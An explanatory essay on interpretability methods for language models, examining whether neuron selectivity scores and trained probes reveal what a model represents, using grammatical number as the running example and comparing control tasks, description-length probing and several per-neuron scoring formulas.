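# Do Neuron Selectivity Scores Show What a Model Represents, or What a Readout Learned?

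## The problem: who did the work, the model or the readout?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers that each change it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. They often ask whether a model represents some concept, such as the difference between singular and plural, and if so, where.

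"Where" often means in which neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the network's internal state, and its activation is the number it outputs at one position of one input. Researchers use the word for coordinates in two different parts of the network. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses it for a unit of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes each position separately. The unit applies its weights and a nonlinear function to the model's running state at that position and outputs one number. Wilam studies OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model with 24 layers of 6,144 such units, or 147,456 neurons in all. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use it for one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output in multilingual BERT, an older model.

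Grammatical number is a convenient example because English verbs depend on it, and other words can separate the verb from the noun that decides its form. "The key to the cabinet" takes "is", while "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are". The noun next to the verb is the same in both, so the model has to carry the subject's number forward. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) fed pairs like these to Pythia-1B, an open research model. They found neurons that were highly active on plural subjects but about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns, and they think of these neurons as "plural detectors". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) had already reported two "number units" in an LSTM, an older recurrent type of network. It is therefore reasonable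 to look for number in individual neurons, but it is hard to know when one has found it.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

The usual tool is a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, records the activations at each noun, labels each noun singular or plural, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on nouns from other sentences. If it gets 95% of them right, the researcher may be tempted to conclude that the model represents number.

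Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained their probes separately from the model and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison holds in that a probe never changes the model, but unlike a thermometer, a probe has its own parameters, which are trained to give the right labels.

That leaves two explanations for the 95%. The network may have computed that "keys" is plural and encoded that fact in its activations. Or the activations may only preserve which word it was, and the probe may have learned a lookup table in which "keys" and "dogs" are plural and "cabinet" is singular. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise this question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training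 data can learn any task from it.

The ambiguity shows up in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) and its lexeme, the base word it belongs to, as "walked" belongs to "walk". They also trained identical probes on random labels, one label per word form, to see how much memorising could achieve. On English, linear probes for inflection reached an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout the network and beat the random-label probes by 0.4 to 0.6. In the early layers, probes for the lexeme reached a similar accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 but beat the random-label probes by almost nothing, a difference that the accuracies alone would not have revealed. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of that early lexeme accuracy. They also caution that there are far more lexemes than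 inflections to choose from, so difficulty may explain part of the contrast between the two tasks.

### The probe-free claim

If the classifier is the problem, the obvious fix is to skip training one and score each neuron directly from its activations on inputs with and without the concept.

In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov proposed a way to rank neurons without a probe. Earlier studies had trained a probe, ranked neurons by their importance to it, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with the top neurons alone. A good classifier could therefore make a bad ranking look good. Their method, Probeless, ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on singular and plural words. Because the ranking comes directly from the data, they describe the method as "free of probing limitations". In context, the claim covers only limitations that might spoil the ranking.

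*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, presents a method for scoring individual neurons in the Qwen3 model. According to the abstract, the method, unlike standard probing, avoids training auxiliary classifiers "and their associated confounds". It uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small respect that makes the second unacceptable. The pairs come from two existing collections, BLiMP for grammar and COMPS for conceptual knowledge. For every neuron in every layer, the method takes the activation at the last token of each sentence and computes a correlation-based score for how reliably the activation distinguishes the acceptable sentence from the unacceptable one. The average score per layer peaks in early layers for syntax and morphology and in middle to late layers for conceptual understanding.

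Wilam also sees an advantage in reading neurons directly, with nothing trained between the model and the measurement. But a reading counts as a measurement only if the researcher states which population of inputs it covers, its unit and, for comparisons across training, its resolution. The researcher must also give evidence that the numbers come from the model's response and not from the inputs or the arithmetic alone. By requiring this evidence, Wilam concedes that inputs and arithmetic can produce impressive numbers by themselves, even without a classifier.

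The probe-free claim is partly right. A fixed rule has no parameters in which to store a lookup table, so the worry about "keys" and "dogs" doesn't apply. But the rule is still a readout, because it turns activations into a statement about number, and it still relies on the researcher's labels for which inputs are plural. It is also more like a probe than you would expect from the name. Wilam's score is essentially a difference between two averages, and Wilam notes that multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the activations gives the direction of a known type of probe.

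### Two meanings of "selectivity"

The word "selectivity" appears on both sides of this argument with different meanings, and a reader who misses the switch will misread the results.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a property of a probe. It is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, where each word type carries a random label. A high value means that the probe does much better on the real labels than memorising alone would allow. The margins that Li and Subramani report are selectivity in this sense, and a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still defines the term this way. Calling this measure "probe selectivity" avoids confusion with neuron selectivity.

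The other meaning comes from neuroscience and describes a single neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index that compares a unit's average activation on the class of inputs that activates it most with its average on all the others. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Other studies use a count instead. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, calls a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. The report finds that 44% of the model's active neurons meet this threshold, and adds that the measure does not capture knowledge. A selectivity score is any such number computed for one neuron without training a classifier.

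Neither quantity can be inferred from the other. Antverg and Belinkov write about individual neurons but use "selectivity" in the probe sense, while the workshop paper's title uses it in the neuron sense. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in a third sense, for a quantity based on how much worse a model predicts text in each language after the researchers overwrite a chosen set of neurons with average values. This tests what the neurons do, which a selectivity score does not.

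### Five claims inside "the model represents number"

Suppose a neuron has a high selectivity score for number. Saying that the model therefore represents number can mean at least five things:

- (a) The neuron's activations differ between the two sets of inputs, singular and plural, by more than chance.
- (b) Number causes the difference, and not something that varies along with number.
- (c) Training produced the difference.
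- (d) Number lies in single neurons, and not only in a pattern across many of them.
- (e) Later layers use it.

Removing the trained classifier rules out one explanation, that the classifier learned the answers, but it doesn't by itself establish any of the five claims. Each claim has a different rival explanation, which needs a separate test to rule out. The following sections cover these tests in the order of the list, which is roughly the order in which a study would run them.

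Chance is a serious alternative explanation because there are so many neurons. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or 131,072 in total. A statistical test with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 1,300 of them even if none has anything to do with grammatical number. Ranking the neurons doesn't solve this, since any ranking has a top 100. Antverg and Belinkov do have evidence against chance. In one layer of multilingual BERT, 70 of the top 100 neurons for number in Spanish are also in the top 100 for French, whereas two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

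Even that overlap leaves (b) open. Spanish and French both usually write the plural with an "s", so some of the shared neurons could be responding to the spelling. Singular and plural forms such as "key" and "keys" differ in spelling and often in frequency, as well as in number. Minimal pairs that match an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one have a different weakness. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" both have a plural subject, so a neuron that separates them may be responding to the verb form, or to a word that does not fit. A score compares two sets of inputs, called its contrast, and the choice of contrast determines what the score can measure.

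Claim (c) needs checking because a network with random weights scrambles its input without destroying it, and some of the scrambled numbers will correlate with almost any distinction. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained molecule-designing network recovered every chemical property to within 0.036 of the trained network's score. Fixed rules have the same problem, since the counting rule of *Agaram 2.5B* classifies 2.5% of the neurons in a Gemma 4 model with random weights as selective for Tamil script. Trained Gemma 4 models reach 14%, so training clearly matters, but its contribution should be measured as the difference between the two figures.

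The difficulty with (d) is that a network need not keep one concept per coordinate. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the toy example of a network with three coordinates that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If only linear steps are involved, one can rewrite the network so that "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4) and the other two concepts are also spread over all three coordinates, without changing its outputs. No single coordinate then means "singular". Nonlinear functions push meaning back towards individual coordinates to some extent, which is a reason to expect MLP units to match single concepts better than the dimensions of a layer's output do. The philosophical paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that representations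 in neural networks are generally not carried by individual neurons, or even by sets of them. Number in Pythia-1B may be a partial exception. Yao and colleagues could largely control agreement, within the route they studied, using 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between positions).

As for (e), some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria proposed by Harding in 2023, under which activations must carry information about a property and the system must use that information for its task. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly argues that information which never reaches the rest of the system may not count as a representation, because it plays no part in explaining behaviour. Experiments also show a gap between carrying information and using it. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov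 found that some features marking plural nouns don't affect the verb (their features are directions extracted by a second trained model, not neurons). Morcos and colleagues switched off units in image classifiers one at a time and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in a small network for digits and negative (−0.428) in networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Antverg and Belinkov report that Probeless tends to pick neurons the model uses, more so than the two probe-based rankings they compared it with. But they learned this from a second experiment, in which they altered the chosen neurons' activations and observed which words the model produced.

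## How a trained probe can add what it reports

### Memorising words

Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word type (distinct word form) a random label, so "keys" might be labelled singular and "dog" plural wherever they occur. The rules of English don't predict these labels, so a probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise its label. On words absent from its training data, it can do no better than chance. Its accuracy therefore measures how well that kind of probe can memorise word labels. Probe selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

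Hewitt and Liang applied the measure to part-of-speech tagging, where a probe sorts words into 45 categories such as singular noun, plural noun and adjective. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations for each category, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a probe selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones. An accuracy of 97% is weak evidence about ELMo when the same probe can get 93% on random labels. The linear probe memorised less, but still a good deal.

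The MLP probe often labeled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, though the corpus annotators had tagged them as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, then combined them. If so, the probe built a category that the model didn't represent in that form.

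The 4.5 points don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from ELMo, because a probe that can memorise may not have done so on the real task, where it can find easier regularities. Low probe selectivity makes the accuracy hard to interpret, but the representation may still be good. Probe selectivity also depends on the number of categories. With equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, guessing gets about half of the random labels right, so probe selectivity for grammatical number can't go much above 50 points. Comparing that figure with one for 45 categories makes little sense.

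Control accuracy also depends on the representation. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe on both the real and control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts a property by prompting. The method scored 74.48% on a control task for part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, and that control accuracy must therefore come entirely from the probe.

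### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question of whether the representation or the probe did the work. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property T, such as number, and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. If half of all nouns are plural, H(T) is 1 bit. If the activations always determine whether a noun is plural, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

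Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected prediction error, measured in bits, cannot fall below it. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex, and there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding the structure in the representation.

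The argument also counts against probing as a whole. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about number than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption for long lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they can't contain less information either. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much about number in BERT as in the raw text, and its results would be informative about English but not about BERT. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it also produces different activations for different sentences.

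Pimentel and colleagues separately object to using control tasks to choose probes. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and, for a new word, the most common label. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, yet knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, starting with its words. Pimentel and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson from the "Systems" mistake, which they think shows that the researcher needs a more accurate probe.

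Instead of random labels, they use a fixed vector for each word as the baseline, which ignores the rest of the sentence. They measure how much more a probe can learn from BERT's activations at a word than from that vector. On part of speech, multilingual BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

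In the other six languages, BERT's estimate for part of speech came out slightly below that of the fixed vectors. In theory this can't happen, because the activations at a word also determine which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to finite training data, which limits how much even a powerful probe can extract. This also weakens the objection somewhat, because no researcher has a perfect probe, and the model's next layer isn't one either. The next layer applies a fixed, limited computation to the activations it receives, so it matters whether number is available in a form that computation can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and end by asking the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

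### Counting the cost of the probe

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure that comes close to this. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels predictable, she can send Bob a probe, followed by whatever he still needs to correct its predictions. The total length of her message is the bits for the probe plus the bits for the labels given the probe. A long lookup table takes more bits to send than a simple rule.

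In a second version, which is easier to run, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She then uses its predictions to compress the next portion, and they both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, the later portions take very few bits. Random labels keep taking many bits for longer, since the probe has to learn them word by word.

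Message length differs from accuracy most clearly on ELMo's word vectors before they have received any context. A probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). A vector without context can't show whether a word like "love" is being used as a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives each word a single random label. However, the random labels required a longer message, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

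The version that penalizes the probe's weights also prunes the probe during training, which shows how large a probe each task needs. On the same vectors, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe small enough to be selective, but here training determines the right size.

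Message length partly answers Pimentel and colleagues, because two representations can contain the same information and still differ in how many bits it takes to extract it. But the length still depends on the readout. Alice and Bob have to agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it, and a different agreement can give a different length. The result still describes a representation together with a family of probes, though it now includes the probe's contribution, measured in bits.

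### Control tasks in recent studies

In 2025, Li and Subramani used control tasks to compare linear probes with MLP probes, as well as to compare two properties. The MLP probes were slightly more accurate at identifying a word's lexeme but less selective, so Li and Subramani attribute some of the extra accuracy to memorising. Hewitt and Liang's finding about ELMo therefore also holds for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

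In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through 19 points in the training of two Pythia models and paired every probe with a control probe. They reported how decodable each property was as probe selectivity, a measure that includes the control in its definition. They also adapted the control to what each probe could memorise. For a statistic about pairs of neighbouring words, they gave each distinct pair its own random label, because a probe could learn a table of pairs.

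They then applied the same subtraction to the directions the probes found. For each probe, they measured how much of the gradient of the model's prediction error lies along the directions the probe relies on, and subtracted the same measurement for the control probe. Without this subtraction, a change during training might only mean that the model had made its words easier or harder to memorise.

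Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, also report "selectivity" and cite Hewitt and Liang, but their control estimates chance performance and can't detect memorising. They trained probes to predict 58 features of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them, from the activations of ten models. For the control, they shuffled the values among the words. Each word had a single set of activations for a given model, layer and extraction method, and they tested each probe on words it had not trained on, so memorising the shuffled values of the training words couldn't improve its score.

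The subtraction also has the odd effect of raising their scores. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the values that the probe predicts, which is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average every time. On shuffled values it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and subtracting a negative number increases the result, so an R² of 0.50 with a shuffled R² of −0.20 becomes a "selectivity" of 0.70. Among the BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 29.66% of cases by plain R², but in 7.41% by the subtracted score. Anyone judging a study of this kind should check what the researchers randomised, and whether the same words appear in both training and test.

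### Probes as judges of neurons

The confound gets worse when researchers look for the neurons that carry number, because they have used probes both to choose the neurons and to check the choice. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on all 9,984 neurons of BERT, where a neuron is one dimension of one layer's output. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, then retrained it on the highest-ranked ones. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe reached 95.9% accuracy with 400 neurons, compared with 96.0% with the full set, and its selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points.

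Durrani and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the smaller probe memorises less and that their selection works. The first conclusion is reasonable, since a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights for storing a lookup table. But a probe on any 400 neurons would have equally few weights, so the rise can't show that they selected the right ones.

Antverg and Belinkov tested how far a probe's accuracy reflects the quality of a neuron ranking by training each probe on other methods' rankings as well as its own. They used a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the activations for each label follow a bell curve. Each probe produces its own ranking of the 768 dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT, and Probeless supplied a third. Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random one. They trained both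 probes on the top neurons of all seven rankings, up to 150 at a time, in 156 configurations. Each configuration combined a language, a grammatical attribute such as number or tense, and one of three layers.

If accuracy measured the quality of a ranking, every proper ranking would beat the random one, and the random one would beat every reversed one, whichever probe did the scoring. Almost half of the configurations followed this pattern. In the others, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own best ranking, though in some of these only after the number of neurons had passed a certain point. (The groups come from a clustering of the accuracy curves, so their boundaries are approximate.)

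In some of these reversals, the Gaussian probe won with bad neurons, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to memorisation. Its probe selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration once the number of neurons was large enough. The Gaussian probe won with bad neurons in most of the part-of-speech configurations, which fits their explanation because a language has only a few pronouns and determiners, so a probe can memorise them. In other reversals, the linear probe won with bad neurons because few or none of the informative neurons followed a bell curve. The Gaussian probe then sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

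The rankings still had some value. With the probe held fixed, a proper ranking usually beat a random one, and a random one usually beat a reversed one. But rankings can't be compared fairly when the probe changes too, as it does when each method is judged by the accuracy of its own probe on its own neurons. A probe's own ranking wasn't always the best one for it, either. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian probe's ranking than its own.

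Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that the choice of neurons can have little effect on a trained classifier's accuracy. They used a linear classifier to detect parts of speech from small sets of BERT's neurons (again, dimensions of a layer's output) and averaged its accuracy over all parts of speech and layers.

| How the neurons were chosen | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
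|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Weights of a linear probe (ridge) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A hundred random neurons did as well as the 30 that Probeless ranked highest. The 0.81 is hard to judge on its own, because guessing may score well if one answer is much more common than the other. Comparing rows avoids this problem. The advantage of Probeless over random selection shrinks from 11 points to 4 as the sets grow, so an accuracy of 0.92 or more with 100 neurons is no evidence that a method has found the right ones. The weight-based ranking scores highest, but the test uses another linear classifier, and Fan and colleagues warn that such a test favours methods that resemble the classifier.

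They take the high scores of random neurons as a sign that the classifier memorises. Durrani and colleagues found something similar on a harder grammatical task, where a random fifth of BERT's neurons scored 71.1% and the top fifth 75.1%. They took it as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the model spreads the information over many neurons. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, but a control task on the same random neurons would help to distinguish them. If the classifier also did well on random labels, that would favour memorising, and if it did badly, redundancy would be the better explanation.

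### Why a probe's weights mislead

Suppose that a probe has memorised nothing, generalises perfectly and has high probe selectivity. Its weights can still point to the wrong neurons.

Suppose neuron 1 outputs a noun's grammatical number plus some noise, and neuron 2 outputs only the same noise. The noise is anything that varies between inputs independently of grammatical number, such as the noun's position in the sentence. Plural is +1, singular is −1, and the noise is either +3 or −3.

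| Input | Neuron 1 (number + noise) | Neuron 2 (noise only) | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, noise +3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Plural, noise −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Singular, noise +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Singular, noise −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Neuron 1 alone predicts grammatical number poorly, because no cut-off classifies more than three of the four inputs correctly. Neuron 2 alone carries no information about number, because it takes the values 3 and −3 equally often for singular and plural. But subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes the noise and leaves exactly the number. A linear probe will learn this subtraction, giving the neurons weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who ranks neurons by the size of their weights will conclude that the two are equally important for number.

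The ranking can even put the uninformative neuron far ahead. If neuron 2 output only a tenth of the noise, 0.3 or −0.3, the probe would need to give it a weight of −10 to cancel the noise in neuron 1. Rescaling both neurons to the same spread prevents this, but neuron 2's weight is still about 95% as large as neuron 1's.

In a more realistic case, each neuron also has a little noise of its own, with a variance of 1. The plural and singular averages differ by 2 for neuron 1 and by 0 for neuron 2, or (2, 0). A standard linear probe, the linear discriminant, multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together within each class. Here the matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 9 off it, so the resulting weights are in the proportion (10, −9). All of neuron 2's weight comes from the noise it shares with neuron 1. Real neurons also share variation,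 and Fan and colleagues describe the neurons in the last layers of the models they studied as highly correlated.

The usual safeguards don't catch this error. The penalty that Durrani and colleagues put on their probe's weights tends to remove neurons that don't help, but neuron 2 does help, so it stays unless the penalty is very strong. Retraining on the top-ranked neurons also seems to confirm the choice, since accuracy falls from 100% to 75% without neuron 2. A control task doesn't catch the error either, because the probe is in fact reading number from the activations.

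This is the best argument for scoring each neuron separately. The difference between a neuron's average activations on plural and singular nouns is 2 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, which correctly identifies neuron 1 as the one that carries number. Each neuron's score is calculated without the others, so shared noise can't make an irrelevant neuron look important.

However, scoring neurons separately can miss what they encode together. Neuron 1's difference of 2 is small next to noise that swings between +3 and −3, so it will rank low on a score that accounts for spread, even though the pair identifies number perfectly. The model's next layer could also perform the same subtraction as the probe, in which case neuron 2 would affect how the model handles number, but a score computed from its activations alone would miss this.

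## Computing a neuron's score without training a classifier

Every selectivity score starts from lists of a neuron's activations. For grammatical number, one list holds its activations on plural nouns and the other its activations on singular nouns. A formula then reduces the lists to a single value, and different formulas discard different information. Two researchers who use different formulas can therefore pick out different neurons, even with the same model and sentences.

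### Differences between averages

The simplest score is Probeless, from Antverg and Belinkov. For a property with two values, it is

score = |average on plural − average on singular|

For a property with more than two values, such as number in Arabic nouns (singular, dual or plural), Probeless adds up this difference over every pair of values. With three values, the middle average cancels out, so the sum depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 3 therefore gets the same score as one with averages of 0, 1.5 and 3, even though the first only separates one value from the other two, while the second distinguishes all three.

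Fan and colleagues use the name Probeless for a slightly different rule. They compare a neuron's activation on words that have a property with its activation on all other words in the corpus, and they keep the sign of the difference. A neuron that responds to nouns in general can then score well for "plural noun", because most of the other words aren't nouns. A neuron whose activation drops on plural nouns ranks at the bottom, even though a drop is as informative as a rise.

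In both versions the score is in the neuron's own units, whose scale differs between neurons. Wilam points out that one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens, so a difference of 0.5 is large for the first and negligible for the second.

Suppose neuron A averages 0.5 on plural nouns and 0 on singular nouns, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. Neuron B averages 3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 4 for each. Ranking the neurons by the difference between their averages puts B first, with 2.0 to A's 0.5. But if the activations are normally distributed and the two kinds of noun are equally common, a cut-off halfway between A's averages classifies 99.4% of nouns correctly. The same method classifies 59.9% correctly for B, compared with 50% for guessing.

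Dividing the difference by the spread fixes this. The standardised difference is 5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks first. Because it is measured in each neuron's own standard deviations, it can be compared between neurons whose activations have different scales.

The researcher still has to decide which spread to divide by. The example uses the spread within each group of nouns. Wilam uses the neuron's spread on ordinary code, measured separately for different kinds of position and token. A score of 2 for the Python "for" loop then means that the neuron's response to "for" is two of these standard deviations higher at the start of a loop than in, say, a comment.

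A standardised score can also rise because the spread has shrunk. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B and measured the size of the model's response to each, across all its neurons. From the start to the end of training, the standardised size rose for 144 constructs, while the raw size fell for 148. Wilam therefore uses standardised differences to identify which neurons respond and raw differences to measure how strong the response is. Neurons that hardly vary cause a similar problem, since dividing by a number close to zero turns a trivial difference into a huge score. Wilam sets a minimum value for the spread to prevent this.

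Welch's t goes one step further and divides by the uncertainty of the difference:

t = (average 1 − average 2) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. With 100 nouns in each group, A gets a t of 35.4 and B gets 3.5. With 10,000 nouns in each group, B also gets 35.4, although it separates singular from plural no better than before. This is because t measures the difference in standard errors, so it reflects how certain the difference is rather than how large. Within one study with groups of equal size, t ranks neurons in the same order as the standardised difference, but its values aren't comparable between studies with different numbers of inputs.

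A localizer compares each unit's responses to two conditions and keeps the units whose responses differ most. Localizers commonly measure this difference with a t-statistic, though any score works. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localizer in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* to find the units most responsive to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven language models.

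All these scores compare averages, so they miss neurons whose outputs differ between two classes but have the same average in both. For example, a neuron might output 0 on every singular noun and either 3 or −3, equally often, on plural nouns. Its output perfectly distinguishes plural from singular nouns, but its average is 0 for both, so its raw difference, standardised difference and t are all 0.

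### Rankings and thresholds

Another group of scores uses only the order of the activations. The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, is the probability that a randomly chosen plural noun produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen singular one. It is 0.5 if the neuron carries no information about number and 1 if every plural noun produces a higher activation than every singular one. An area of 0 is just as informative as 1, because the order is perfectly reversed. Neuron A has an area of about 0.9998, and neuron B has an area of 0.64.

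The ROC area has no unit, and rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change it. But once the neuron's activation is higher for every plural noun than for every singular one, the area stays at 1 however far apart the two groups are. Wilam hit this limit with trained probes. On the fully trained OpenCoder, linear probes had a median accuracy of 0.999 across 164 constructs, and neither accuracy nor ROC area showed which constructs the model distinguished more strongly or how this changed during training.

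In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) instead used average precision to find neurons that respond to one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. They took 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire, each labelled with a trait. For each neuron, they sorted the statements by its pre-activation (the number it computes before applying its nonlinear function) at the last token. For each statement about the target trait, one calculates the share of statements in the sorted list, up to and including that one, that concern the trait. The average of these shares is the neuron's average precision. In Llama 3, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

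Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list than the ROC area does. With two plural nouns and three singular ones, a neuron that ranks the plurals first and fourth has an average precision of (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. One that ranks them second and third gets (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. The ROC area is 0.67 for both. A neuron whose activation drops when the concept is present gets a low average precision, so a researcher who only looks at high scores will miss it. The chance score also depends on the inputs. If 12 of the 60 statements concern a trait, a random order gives 0.25 on average, so a score of 0.5 is well above chance. With two large groups of equal size, a random order gives about 0.5.

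Intersection over union, or IoU, goes further and reduces each activation to a yes or a no. Fan and colleagues take it from earlier work on images by Mu and Andreas. A neuron counts as active on a word if its activation exceeds a cut-off, which the researcher sets at some percentile. The score is then

IoU = (words where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (words where either is true)

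The score runs from 0 to 1, but the highest value a neuron can reach depends on the cut-off and on how common the concept is. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 words contains 100 country names, and the cut-off keeps the top 5% of activations, or 500 words. A neuron whose 100 highest activations fall on the 100 country names scores 100/500 = 0.2. Comparing rare and common concepts at the same cut-off therefore tends to produce higher scores for the common ones.

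### Scores for several classes at once

The class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used for image classifiers compares one class with all the others:

index = (highest class average − average of the rest) / (highest class average + average of the rest)

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit is never active.

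The denominator makes the index depend on where zero lies on the neuron's scale. Neuron A gets an index of 1 because its average on singular nouns is exactly 0, and neuron B gets 0.5. If 10 is added to every activation of both neurons, they separate the nouns as well as before, but A's index falls to 0.02 and B's to 0.08, so B now ranks first. Negative averages can also push the index above its intended maximum of 1. For example, averages of 0.5 and −0.4 give an index of 9. The index therefore suits neurons that never output negative numbers, but the neurons in many current language models do output them.

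Another weakness that Morcos and colleagues mention is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which should pick up such units, and found similar results. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the same name for a different formula, so readers also need to check which one a study means. The 2017 index depends on how many classes appear among the images that activate a neuron most, with each image weighted by its activation.

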